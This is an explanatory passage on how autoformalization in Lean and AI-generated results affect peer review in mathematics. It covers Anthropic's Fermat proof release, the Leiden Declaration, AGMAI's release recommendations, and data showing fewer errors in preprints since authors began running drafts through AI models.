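Buzzard expects autoformalization to make reviewing mathematics papers "far less painful". If Wiles had submitted his 1993 manuscript with a complete Lean proof, Katz would not have needed to spend a summer checking it line by line. He would still have had to check that the Lean statement, including its definition of a modular curve, matched the theorem in the paper. He could have spent the rest of his time judging whether the argument was clear and what else it might prove.

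Checking the details forces referees to understand a paper well, and some of them would probably read less carefully if it had already passed a machine check. An editor who wants that understanding would have to ask referees for it separately.

Anthropic expects authors to publish an exposition that people can understand alongside a formal proof, and does not think the formal proof should replace it. It argues that formal checks may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI-generated results. Fermat's Last Theorem already had an exposition, but somebody has to write one for a new AI result.

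The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, says proofs are valuable for the understanding they give as well as for their certainty. It warns that AI is putting increasing pressure on the review system, and that formal proofs can mislead when the translation into code is wrong.

More detailed recommendations came in September, after a survey of mathematicians that drew over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks AI companies to formalize their results where possible, and to help pay for the work of understanding results that nobody yet understands. The recommendations are mainly for new mathematics and appeared after the Fermat release, but that release already met some of them:

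| AGMAI's recommendation | Anthropic's Fermat release |
|---|---|
| A formal proof that others can check with comparator | Yes |
| A readable account in the style of a mathematical paper | A walk-through, plus the existing literature |
| Credit to the sources of the ideas | References in the timeline and credit for adapted files |
| The model's name, the prompts and the estimated cost | A description of an unnamed model, a few prompts and a token count |

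Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require authors to describe in detail how they used AI. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a public site where mathematicians could examine, correct and attribute AI-generated proofs, because he doubts that existing journals can handle them.

Authors have already changed their habits without waiting for new rules. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. He compares 656 preprints from before August 2026 with 137 from August and September. The share in which a central claim had a counterexample and needed reworking fell from 5.95% to 1.46%, but the second figure represents only two papers, so the size of the fall is very uncertain.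 The share with smaller, easily repaired errors fell from about 30% to 16%. If AI checks caused even part of these declines, referees are already receiving cleaner papers, most of which contain no Lean code.
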